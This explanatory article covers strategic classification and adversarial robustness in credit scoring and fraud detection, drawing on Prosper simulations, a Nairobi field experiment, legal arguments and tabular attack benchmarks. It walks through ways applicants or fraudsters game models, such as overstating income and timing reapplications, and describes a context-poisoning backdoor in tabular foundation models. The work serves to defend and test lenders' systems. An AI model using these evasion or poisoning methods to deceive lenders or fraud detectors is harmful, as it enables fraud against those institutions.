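Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an enemy, but most people who want to know a lender's rule are ordinary applicants. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features to get a better result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model, taken from Hardt and co-authors (2016).

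The lender first commits to a classifier f, which returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An applicant with features x then chooses new features u, weighing the result against the cost c(x, u) of the change:

Δ_f(x) = argmax_u { f(u) − c(x, u) }.

Going from refusal to approval is worth 2 on this scale. An applicant whom the lender would refuse therefore makes the cheapest change that wins approval if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The change doesn't affect the applicant's true class h(x), meaning whether they would repay. The lender's error is the share of people it misjudges after everyone has made their move:

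err(f) = P[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x)) ].

Suppose that people with a natural credit score of 600 or more repay and the others don't. Anyone can add up to 50 points through easy tricks, such as holding several credit cards. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, people with natural scores as low as 550 will get loans. If it instead announces a cutoff of 650, only people with a natural score of 600 or more can reach it. The lender then makes no mistakes, although some good borrowers have to use the tricks to get a loan.

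Earlier research assumed applicants know the lender's decision rule exactly. Ghalme and colleagues study what happens when the lender raises the approval threshold to account for gaming but doesn't announce the change.

### The price of opacity

In their model, applicants who don't know the rule look at the features and results of m other people. From these they form an estimate f̂ and respond to that instead. The price of opacity (POP) is the error this adds:

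POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

The effect of secrecy on a lender's error is its error when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule minus its error when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the example, suppose applicants estimate the bar at 640 instead of 650. The estimate is wrong only for scores between 640 and 650. But everyone with a natural score from 600 to 640 raises it only to 640, and people between 640 and 650 see no reason to raise theirs. The lender refuses all of them, although all would have repaid. A 10-point error in the estimate therefore loses the lender customers across a 50-point range. Guessing too high does less harm here. With an estimate of 660, only people between 600 and 610 give up, and the rest clear the bar with points to spare. Applicants who aim above their estimate would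 avoid much of the damage.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision depends on whether they know the rule the enlargement set, E. They prove that everyone in E would get approval under a published rule and a refusal under a secret one. Secrecy helps the lender if these people are mostly bad risks, and harms it if they are mostly good ones. The price must be positive if

P(E) > 2 · err(f, f).

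A refusal in E corrects a mistake only if the lender would have misjudged that person under the published rule, so corrections can't outnumber the published rule's mistakes. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy turns approval into refusal for 12%. Then secrecy corrects the decision for at most 5% of applicants and misjudges at least another 7%, so the error rate rises by at least two percentage points.

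A lender is most likely to meet this condition if its model is accurate and many applicants are just below the bar. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price, where secrecy helped the lender. The result applies to a lender that has already accounted for gaming. A lender that keeps the bar at 600 and announces it lets everyone above 550 reach it by gaming, and may well be better off keeping it secret.

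#### Simulations on Prosper loans

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They used six features that applicants could plausibly influence, including the amount requested, the use of bank cards, the number of credit inquiries and the length of the credit history. They simulated how each applicant would respond after seeing the features and results of m others.

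When the simulated applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy raised the lender's error by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, it still raised the error by about 4 points. By 1,024 examples, most applicants moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the approval boundary.

Much of this harm fell on good applicants. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the good ones whom the published rule would have approved. Prosper's data also include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what people would learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan on her true features, but all except one of her contacts had been refused, which misled her into changing her features and losing the loan. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to people who know few successful borrowers.

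The labels in this experiment come from Prosper's own risk scores, so the errors are disagreements with those scores. Defaults may follow a different pattern. The simulated applicants saw all six features of everyone they learned from, and only the rule was secret. If a lender also hid some features, both honest and dishonest applicants would probably guess worse, but the experiment does not show which group this would hinder more.

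In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy hurts the lender because it no longer knows how applicants will respond. They show that the usual theory applies again if the lender can predict how applicants will misread its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with the first proof in strategic classification that hiding the rule can make the classifier less accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses an economic model to identify a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by being transparent.

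### A field experiment in Kenya

A simulation has to assume how people respond to a rule, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, observed how 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi responded. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app records how people use their phones and a model turns these records into a credit score. About 27% of adults in Kenya had such a loan outstanding at the time. Lending rules prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid people according to what the model predicted about them, such as a high income.

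The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and each week it assigned every participant one of three kinds of task at random:

1. In control weeks, people received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
2. In simple tasks, the app paid for one named behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
3. In complex tasks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, a high-income earner.

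The complex tasks tested the effect of secrecy. In half of the design, the formula was hidden, and people knew only what the app was predicting and how much they could earn. In the disclosed version, they also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator that showed the payment for any pattern of phone use.

#### What it costs to change a feature

The simple tasks measured how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ², so someone offered β for each action does β/c more of it. The online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated c for every behaviour tested. The last column below follows from the formula.

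| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Predicted change per week for one US cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Texts sent on the quietest day | 3.03 | 0.3 more |

The last row matters for engineered features. Raising the number of texts on the quietest day costs nearly ninety times as much as raising the total, probably because a person may have to send extra texts on several days to move the minimum. The people in these tasks knew exactly which behaviour the app was paying for, so the difficulty comes from how the feature combines the records and would remain if the feature leaked. A lender can gain protection without relying on secrecy by looking for aggregates that are hard to change even when people know about them.

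The 10% of people who were best at changing their behaviour found it at least twice as easy as the 10% who were worst.

#### Hidden and disclosed rules

Björkegren and colleagues compared two ways of building a rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features, and it treats people's behaviour as fixed. The manipulation-robust rule takes the estimated costs into account. If x is a person's natural behaviour and C holds the costs, the rule chooses the intercept α and weights β that minimise

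E[ (y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))² ],

where y is the correct payment and C⁻¹β is the change that the weights themselves will provoke. For income, the standard rule gave a large negative weight to texts sent, which are very easy to change. The robust rule reduced that weight by almost three quarters and relied mostly on calls made.

The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the complex tasks.

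| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. If a lender switched to the robust rule and published it, the error would be 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard rule. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively, so the 9.3% figure could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put this figure at about 8%.

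Secrecy did protect the standard rule. When the rule was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% after disclosure. People who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong, as in the simulations on Prosper loans, but here their mistakes kept the predictions accurate because the rule was not designed to account for gaming.

However, the experiment's conditions favoured the hidden rule. Participants were ordinary phone users, and nobody who saw the disclosed rule for a prediction was later given the same task with the rule hidden. A real borrower can apply repeatedly and swap advice with friends. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who studied one digital lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

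The disclosed rules were also unusually easy to follow, since each had at most three features and came with a calculator. A published model with 200 features might confuse people nearly as much as a secret one.

Most companies combine secrecy with regular retraining, which replaces the secret rule once people have worked it out. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule that is repeatedly retrained on people's responses to the previous version. Each version seemed to predict well on its training data, but the squared error in use swung between roughly 4,200 and 1,500 from one round to the next and still hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had an error of about 7. They chose the numbers to make manipulation severe, and the simulated people responded perfectly to each new version, so real retraining should do better. The simulation still shows why a good fit to last quarter's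 data is poor evidence that retraining has dealt with manipulation.

Few lenders could run an experiment like the one in Nairobi to estimate the costs. The 2026 appendix tests a cheaper substitute, asking people in a survey how they would respond. The survey gave most of the expected improvement in predicting income under a disclosed rule, with a predicted error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the robust rule based on the experiment. It gave no improvement in predicting intelligence.

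### The legal debate

Companies and governments often cite gaming as a reason not to explain their models. NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, a summary of the legal debate, lists credit risk among the uses for which they claim to need secrecy. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that this reason does not hold in general, because people can game a decision only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. To recognise those situations, they ask how closely the feature follows what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

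The questions give different answers for different features. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

| Feature | Tie to repayment | Easy to alter? | Would altering it cause a wrong decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from bank records | Close | No | Seldom, since a real rise helps repayment |
| Stated income, unchecked | Close if true | Yes | Yes |
| Recent applications, v | Moderate | Only by waiting | Sometimes |
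| Texts sent | Weak | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy adds little in the first two rows. A lender has no reason to fear that applicants will earn more, and applicants already suspect that stating a higher income helps, so the remedy for false statements is to verify income. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the number of texts, which few people would think to change but anyone could change once they knew it affected their score.

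A lender can reply that features like the last one are sometimes all it has. Many people who apply for digital credit have no record at a bureau, and without their phone data the lender might have to refuse them. Disclosing this kind of model raised its error by a measured 23%, and even the robust rule did not clearly eliminate that rise. A lender also cannot disclose its rule only to honest applicants. Most applicants may never use the information, but one organised group could use it many times. A secret that lasts until the next retraining therefore still saves money, even though it would fail both tests that Carlini and colleagues set.

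This reply is strong for particular features, and it is compatible with Cofone and Strandburg's argument, which is against the blanket claim. A lender who relies on it must say which features need to stay hidden and what it would lose by revealing them. But the reply doesn't justify hiding everything about a model. The Kenyan experiment compared a rule people knew almost nothing about with one they could enter into a calculator. The notices and explanations that lenders owe applicants usually fall between these extremes, naming some factors but no weights, and the experiment did not measure how much lenders would lose by disclosing that much.

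## How to write and test a threat model for a feature pipeline

Before deciding which features to hide, a lender needs a written, testable threat model to measure how much protection hiding them provides. It should start with the raw inputs, because an applicant also has to start there, and follow each possible change through the pipeline to a decision and a loss.

### Writing the threat model

The work takes five steps:

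1. List every raw input, who supplies it and how the lender checks it.
2. Map each input to the features it moves.
3. State what the attacker knows about those features, item by item.
4. Set a cost for each change, a limit on the number of queries, and the feedback that each query returns.
5. Define success in money as well as in wrong decisions.

For the second step, the lender should run the pipeline, since its documentation may be out of date. Changing one input at a time and comparing the resulting feature vectors will reveal most of the links. This test will miss features that respond only when two inputs change together, and features like v, the count of recent applications, which rises with each submission even if the applicant changes nothing. The lender should also submit an unaltered application twice and compare the results.

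The next two tables apply these steps to the invented applicant, who earns 3,000 a month, needs a loan of at least 9,000 and is willing to overstate their income. In this example, the lender offers terms of 12 to 48 months and asks for payslips if the stated income is above 3,500.

| Raw input | Source | Check | Possible change | Features moved | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Applicant | None | 9,000 to 12,000 | r, a | A smaller loan |
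| Term | Applicant | None | 12 to 48 months | r | More interest on a longer loan |
| Monthly income | Applicant | Payslips above 3,500 | Up to 3,500 | r | Legal risk |
| Existing repayments | Credit bureau | Comes directly from the bureau | None on the day | r | – |
| Earlier applications | Lender's records | None needed | One more with each attempt, fewer after 90 days | v | Time |
| Other people's loans | Lender's records | None needed | None | a | – |

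Nobody types the last two inputs into a form, but the lender can't predict v or a without them.

| Part of the threat model | Entry for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Features known to exist | r, but not v or a |
| Formulas known | r, approximately |
| Values known | Own income, debts and past applications, but not the peer median |
| Constraints known | Those that the form enforces |
| Weights and training data | None |
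| Queries | Three recorded applications within 90 days |
| Feedback | Approval or refusal, with the principal reasons |
| Success | Approval of a loan that will default, weighted by the lender's loss |

The entries on knowledge describe what the applicant knows before the first attempt. If the refusal notice lists "number of recent applications", the applicant learns that v exists, and a simulated attacker should be able to use that knowledge.

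The lender is vulnerable under this threat model. An applicant who states an income of 3,500 on the first application gets a risk score of 1.086, well below the threshold of 1.15. If the lender has already refused a truthful application, stating 3,500 fails over 24 months, with a score of 1.186, but succeeds over 30 months, with a score of 1.129. The lender could catch this by comparing the incomes on the two forms. A test that scores each altered row separately can't show whether this check works.

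#### Measuring success

Researchers usually report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that cause a wrong decision, or the robust accuracy. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, these add up to 100% only if every attacked case is one the model originally got right. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 loans that would default, and an attack overturns 35 of those refusals. The success rate is 50%, but the robust accuracy is 35%, because the model now refuses only 35 of the 100 bad loans.

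Neither figure measures how much money the lender loses. Suppose that model A lets through 5% of attacks with an average loss of 9,000, and model B lets through 10% with an average loss of 3,000. With 100 attacks a month, A loses 45,000 and B loses 30,000, although B lets through twice as many attacks. But if B also refuses 40 more good borrowers a month than A, each worth 500 in profit, its total cost is 50,000 and A is the better choice. Above about 133 attacks a month, B is better. A lender therefore can't choose between the two without estimating how common attacks are.

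### When a feature-space test covers the threat

Let A(x) be the set of applications that the attacker could submit in place of x, and let B(φ(x)) be the set of feature vectors that the tester considers. The test covers the threat only if

φ(A(x)) ⊆ B(φ(x)).

The tests must cover every feature vector that a feasible application could produce. If the pipeline also uses past records, A(x) must include ways of changing them, such as waiting or applying again.

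Freezing aggregate features can break this condition. Suppose the lender has verified the applicant's income, and the applicant insists on borrowing 12,000 over 24 months. A tester who freezes v at 1 finds no way to get approval, but this set B leaves out v = 0, which the applicant can reach by waiting.

Freezing v can also make the lender look weaker than it is. With v fixed at 1, a request for a 36-month term appears to succeed with a score of 1.089. But if the applicant makes that request just after a refusal, v is 2 and the lender refuses again. Freezing v therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who reapplies immediately, though it understates the danger from one who waits.

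Allowing impossible vectors also exaggerates the danger. An applicant with the same finances, a verified income and v = 4 can lower their risk only to 1.217, by asking for 9,000 over 48 months, so the lender refuses every application they could make. If a tester leaves v and a unchanged but lets r fall to 0.20, the score drops to 1.10 and the tester records a successful attack. The applicant can't reach that ratio, because it would require total repayments of 600 a month and they already pay 700 on other debts.

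If B is too large, some of the reported attacks may be impossible, but a complete search that finds none still shows that the lender is safe from the modeled attacker. If B is too small, a search that finds no attacks is only weak evidence of safety. A lender that wants assurance should therefore start with a large B, then check whether a feasible application can produce each successful vector.

To test whether B is large enough, the lender can generate several thousand applications from A(x), including the extremes of each range, and run them through the pipeline. A single feature vector outside B shows that the test doesn't cover the threat. If all the vectors are inside B, that is some evidence that B is large enough, but other applications might still produce vectors outside it. If the lender has enough computing time, it can avoid the problem by altering only raw inputs and running the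 real pipeline on every attempt.

### Testing with the pipeline hidden and known

A lender can find out how much of its protection depends on secrecy by running the same test twice. In one run, the attacker sees only what an applicant would see. In the other, the attacker also has the pipeline's code and can try applications privately before submitting one. The feasible changes, costs, query budget and feedback stay the same. Both runs should use a copy of the system so the test applications don't enter anyone's real credit record.

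In the invented case, asking for 48 months after the first refusal succeeds unless the applicant tries 30 months in between. An applicant who knows that each attempt raises v would skip the 30-month request.

Now suppose that a lender tests 200 refused applications in both versions, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds with pipeline known | Fails with pipeline known |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with pipeline hidden | 20 | 4 |
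| Fails with pipeline hidden | 42 | 134 |

The attacker succeeds in 12% of cases with the pipeline hidden and in 31% with it known. The difference of 19 percentage points is the protection the lender would lose if the code leaked. Because both versions of the test use the same 200 applications, the estimate of this difference is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 25 points. The lender should also compare the losses in money, since an informed attacker may obtain more and larger loans.

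Further versions can reveal one item at a time, such as the formulas without the current values. This would show whether the protection depends mainly on the formulas, which can leak all at once, or on the values, which a thief must obtain for each victim.

If the hidden version is tested with a weak attacker, the comparison will make secrecy look more useful than it is. The lender should use a skilled person who has never seen the pipeline, or a search program that learns from each answer.

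Comparing an attack with random changes helps to judge its result. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, where they attacked models that detect network intrusions. For each optimised change, they also tried random noise under the same size limit, and the optimised changes worked better in most settings. If an attacker without the pipeline does no better than random changes within the same limits, the attacker has learned nothing useful about the hidden features.

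### What current benchmarks test

Simonetto and colleagues called for new threat models, but their TabularBench does not hide any features. It applies CAA, the combination of gradient attacks and genetic search described earlier, to the finished features. The altered record must satisfy the domain constraints and stay within a fixed distance of the original.

The table gives the benchmark's results on Lending Club loans, as the percentage of defaulting loans that each neural network refused.

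| Network | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack overturned about 89% of TabTransformer's correct refusals after standard training, but only about 5% after adversarial training. RLN improved by about as much, VIME improved little, and STG and TabNet got worse. STG was the most robust network before adversarial training, but afterwards it missed most bad loans even without an attack, and TabNet approved all of them.

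The benchmark covers more than 200 models, many of them trained with additional synthetic data. On the credit data, a model's performance without an attack was only weakly correlated with its robustness after standard training (0.15), but the correlation was 0.76 after adversarial training.

TabTransformer's 70.3% is good evidence that a network can learn to resist a well-informed attacker who edits columns within a small distance. Applicants face different limits, because typing a much higher income takes no more effort than typing a slightly higher one. A distance limit may therefore exclude lies that are easy to tell. The benchmark also holds fixed the 19 features that Lending Club controls. If a lender sets its interest rate or risk grade partly from the application, changing the form would change those too, and freezing them could break the coverage condition. The results don't show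 how an attacker would perform without knowing the features.

TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, is further from lending, as none of its eleven datasets concerns credit scoring. It tests five white-box attacks on four models. Its only feature engineering is routine preprocessing, such as filling in missing values and scaling numbers, and the attacker changes the data after these steps. The attacks are untargeted, so changing a good borrower's approval to a refusal would count as a success.

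The benchmark's results are more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating what an applicant could do. On electricity-price data, all the attacks had high success rates. On census and criminal-justice data, three attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature did better than two that limit the overall distance. The two transformer models generally withstood larger changes than the simpler models, particularly on the census data.

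#### Foundation models and tools from 2026

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested the CAA attack on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These models are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples, called the context. The attacker could see the model's weights and the context. On the Lending Club data, the attack cut the share of defaulting loans that TabPFNv2 refused from 59.7% to 9.0%, and the share that TabICL refused from 59.6% to 10.2%. The tree-based XGBoost did about as badly, with its share falling from 67.9% to 10.3%.

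Djilani and colleagues also tried attacks prepared on a different model, which the attacker then used without access to the target.

| Model used to prepare the attack | Bad loans TabPFNv2 still refused | Bad loans TabICL still refused |
|---|---|---|
| VIME | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| XGBoost | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| STG | 52.1% | 52.2% |

An attacker who happened to choose VIME as the surrogate did about as well as one with full access, while one who chose STG achieved little, so hiding the model gave unreliable protection. This experiment does not measure the effect of hiding the features, because the surrogate always had the same columns as the target.

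Djilani and colleagues also made a foundation model more robust, without changing its weights, by replacing examples in its context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. The share of bad loans it refused under attack rose from 9.9% to 41.2%. They also cite 81.5% for STG after adversarial training on the same data, compared with 12.1% in TabularBench. STG's low result in TabularBench may therefore have come from the training settings rather than the type of network.

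Nassiri and colleagues ran evasion tests on TabICL, XGBoost and TabPFN-2.5 (a successor to TabPFNv2). They let the attacker change every feature and did not enforce relations between features, so they describe the result as a vulnerability in "model-space" and don't claim that real network traffic could produce every altered record.

In their other experiments, they added a recognisable pattern to 10 of the 2,000 rows in the context and labelled those rows harmless. Malicious traffic with the same pattern then passed as harmless about 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and over 99% of the time with TabICL. A lender that uses such a model should therefore list the past loans in the context as a raw input, and record who can add to or alter them.

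*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a testing tool that comes closer to an outsider's position in one respect, because four of its five attacks need only the model's outputs. But these attacks submit finished features. The tool can round numbers and ensure that each category column has exactly one value, but the validity checks the paper describes do not compare a ratio with the fields used to compute it, so an altered r with an unchanged income would pass.

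None of these studies hides the feature pipeline from the attacker. Benchmarks that measure accuracy without an attacker have a related gap. *TabPrep* (2026), which proposes an automatic method, argues that feature engineering is part of real systems but "entirely absent from modern benchmarks". A lender that wants to know what its hidden features contribute will have to run its own tests.

### Feedzai's defence

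*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* uses the propagation method described earlier to train a more robust model. Except where the method approximates, every vector in the test comes from a payment someone could make.

The payment network's data contained about 180 million transactions. After computing about 250 engineered features, the team kept the 34 million payments made without a physical card, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The real share would be lower, because the sample included every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others. The team trained the model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, on ten weeks of payments, tuned it on the next four weeks and tested it on the last six.

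#### The cost scale

The team interviewed fraud experts and used their answers to set a cost for each change, scaled so that making every change to the fullest extent costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card number, with other card details unchanged | 33 |
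| Entirely different card | 49 |

Changing the location costs little because a fraudster can disguise it with a virtual private network. Raising or lowering the amount costs more because the fraudster may lose several cards while finding an amount that works, and a smaller amount also means less profit. The costs for time and amount grow logarithmically, so each further hour of delay adds less than the one before. The team call the values well motivated but illustrative, so another company would need to set its own.

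With a budget of 30, the fraudster can change the amount and location but not the card. With a budget of 65, the fraudster can use a different card and still make some other changes. Each budget is therefore easy to explain to someone who knows fraud, unlike a distance between feature vectors.

Random changes, with 500 attempts per payment, fooled the undefended model in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the budget. Success jumped once the fraudster could afford a new card, which resets the card's history. A greedy search, which repeatedly tries changing every field and keeps the single best change, did better at nearly all budgets. The random attacks needed only the model's decisions, while the greedy search also used the model's score for every attempt. Neither method required knowledge of the formulas, but both needed far more attempts than a real fraudster could make.

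#### Results of the training

In each round of training, the team attacked a share of the frauds in the training data, kept the fraud labels and continued training the model on the altered payments. They then attacked the updated model, because changes that fooled the old version might no longer work. Attacking 5% of the frauds gave the best balance between robustness and ordinary performance.

They measured performance by the partial area under the ROC curve, which summarises how many frauds a model catches at thresholds where it wrongly flags at most 1% of genuine payments. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% in this measure. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models remained far more robust.

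In return, the trained models lost 4% to 7% of their performance when nobody attacked, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. During tuning, the best setting for a budget of 30 had lost only about 1%. A company should therefore measure this loss on later data before relying on such a model.

The model trained with an attack budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar results because both allow the same kinds of change. A company therefore needs a realistic estimate of the attacker's budget before it starts training.

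A rough calculation estimates how common attacks must be for the defence to be worthwhile. Suppose that performance translates directly into money, and that the defence saves 30% on attacked frauds but loses 4% to 7% on the others. It then breaks even when attackers adapt about 12% of frauds to the model if the loss is 4%, or about 19% if the loss is 7%. A real company would also have to count the genuine payments it blocks and the cost of the extra training.

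### Training on stylised attacks

The Feedzai team needed a simulated pipeline to produce their training examples. Training on edited feature vectors takes less work, but the results can be misleading. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained models on Lending Club data in which 20% of the examples were adversarial. The table shows the share of defaulting loans that their transformer model caught. FGSM takes one step of fixed size along the model's gradient, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The noise attack sets some values to their extremes.

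| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM examples | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With DeepFool examples | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The model trained on FGSM examples caught far more defaulters when they altered their features with FGSM than when they did not. According to Niewzwaag and colleagues, this is because FGSM shifts the features by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. Each model's approval rate for good loans was the same with and without FGSM, which implies that the attack altered only loans that would default. In the experiment, signs of tampering were therefore also signs of default. A real lender would also see good borrowers who round up their income, and a model trained this way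 might refuse them.

Overall accuracy was also misleading for the model trained on FGSM examples. This model caught fewer defaulters on unaltered loans, but its accuracy on them rose from 82.4% to 84.6% because it approved more of the good loans, which are much more common. Mixed training worked better. The resulting model caught almost as many defaulters as the original model on unaltered loans and far more under DeepFool.

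Unrealistic training examples can still help. In the earlier Lending Club experiments, training on examples that ignored the domain constraints protected two of three networks against a constrained attack. A lender can use such examples if they are easier to produce, but should test the finished model with attacks that start from the raw inputs and were not used in training.

A lender could also make its model rely more on features that attackers can't control. In the invented model, halving the weight on r would halve the benefit of stating an income of 3,600, from 0.133 to 0.067. But it would also halve the effect of real differences in what applicants can afford, making the model less useful for honest applications. Verifying income would remove the benefit of lying without changing the weight.

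An attacker may also be able to change features that seem out of reach, for example by switching to another card. Grouping some of the card features by device or merchant as well would make switching cards less effective. A loan applicant could similarly apply under another identity, so a lender that relies heavily on v also relies on its identity checks.
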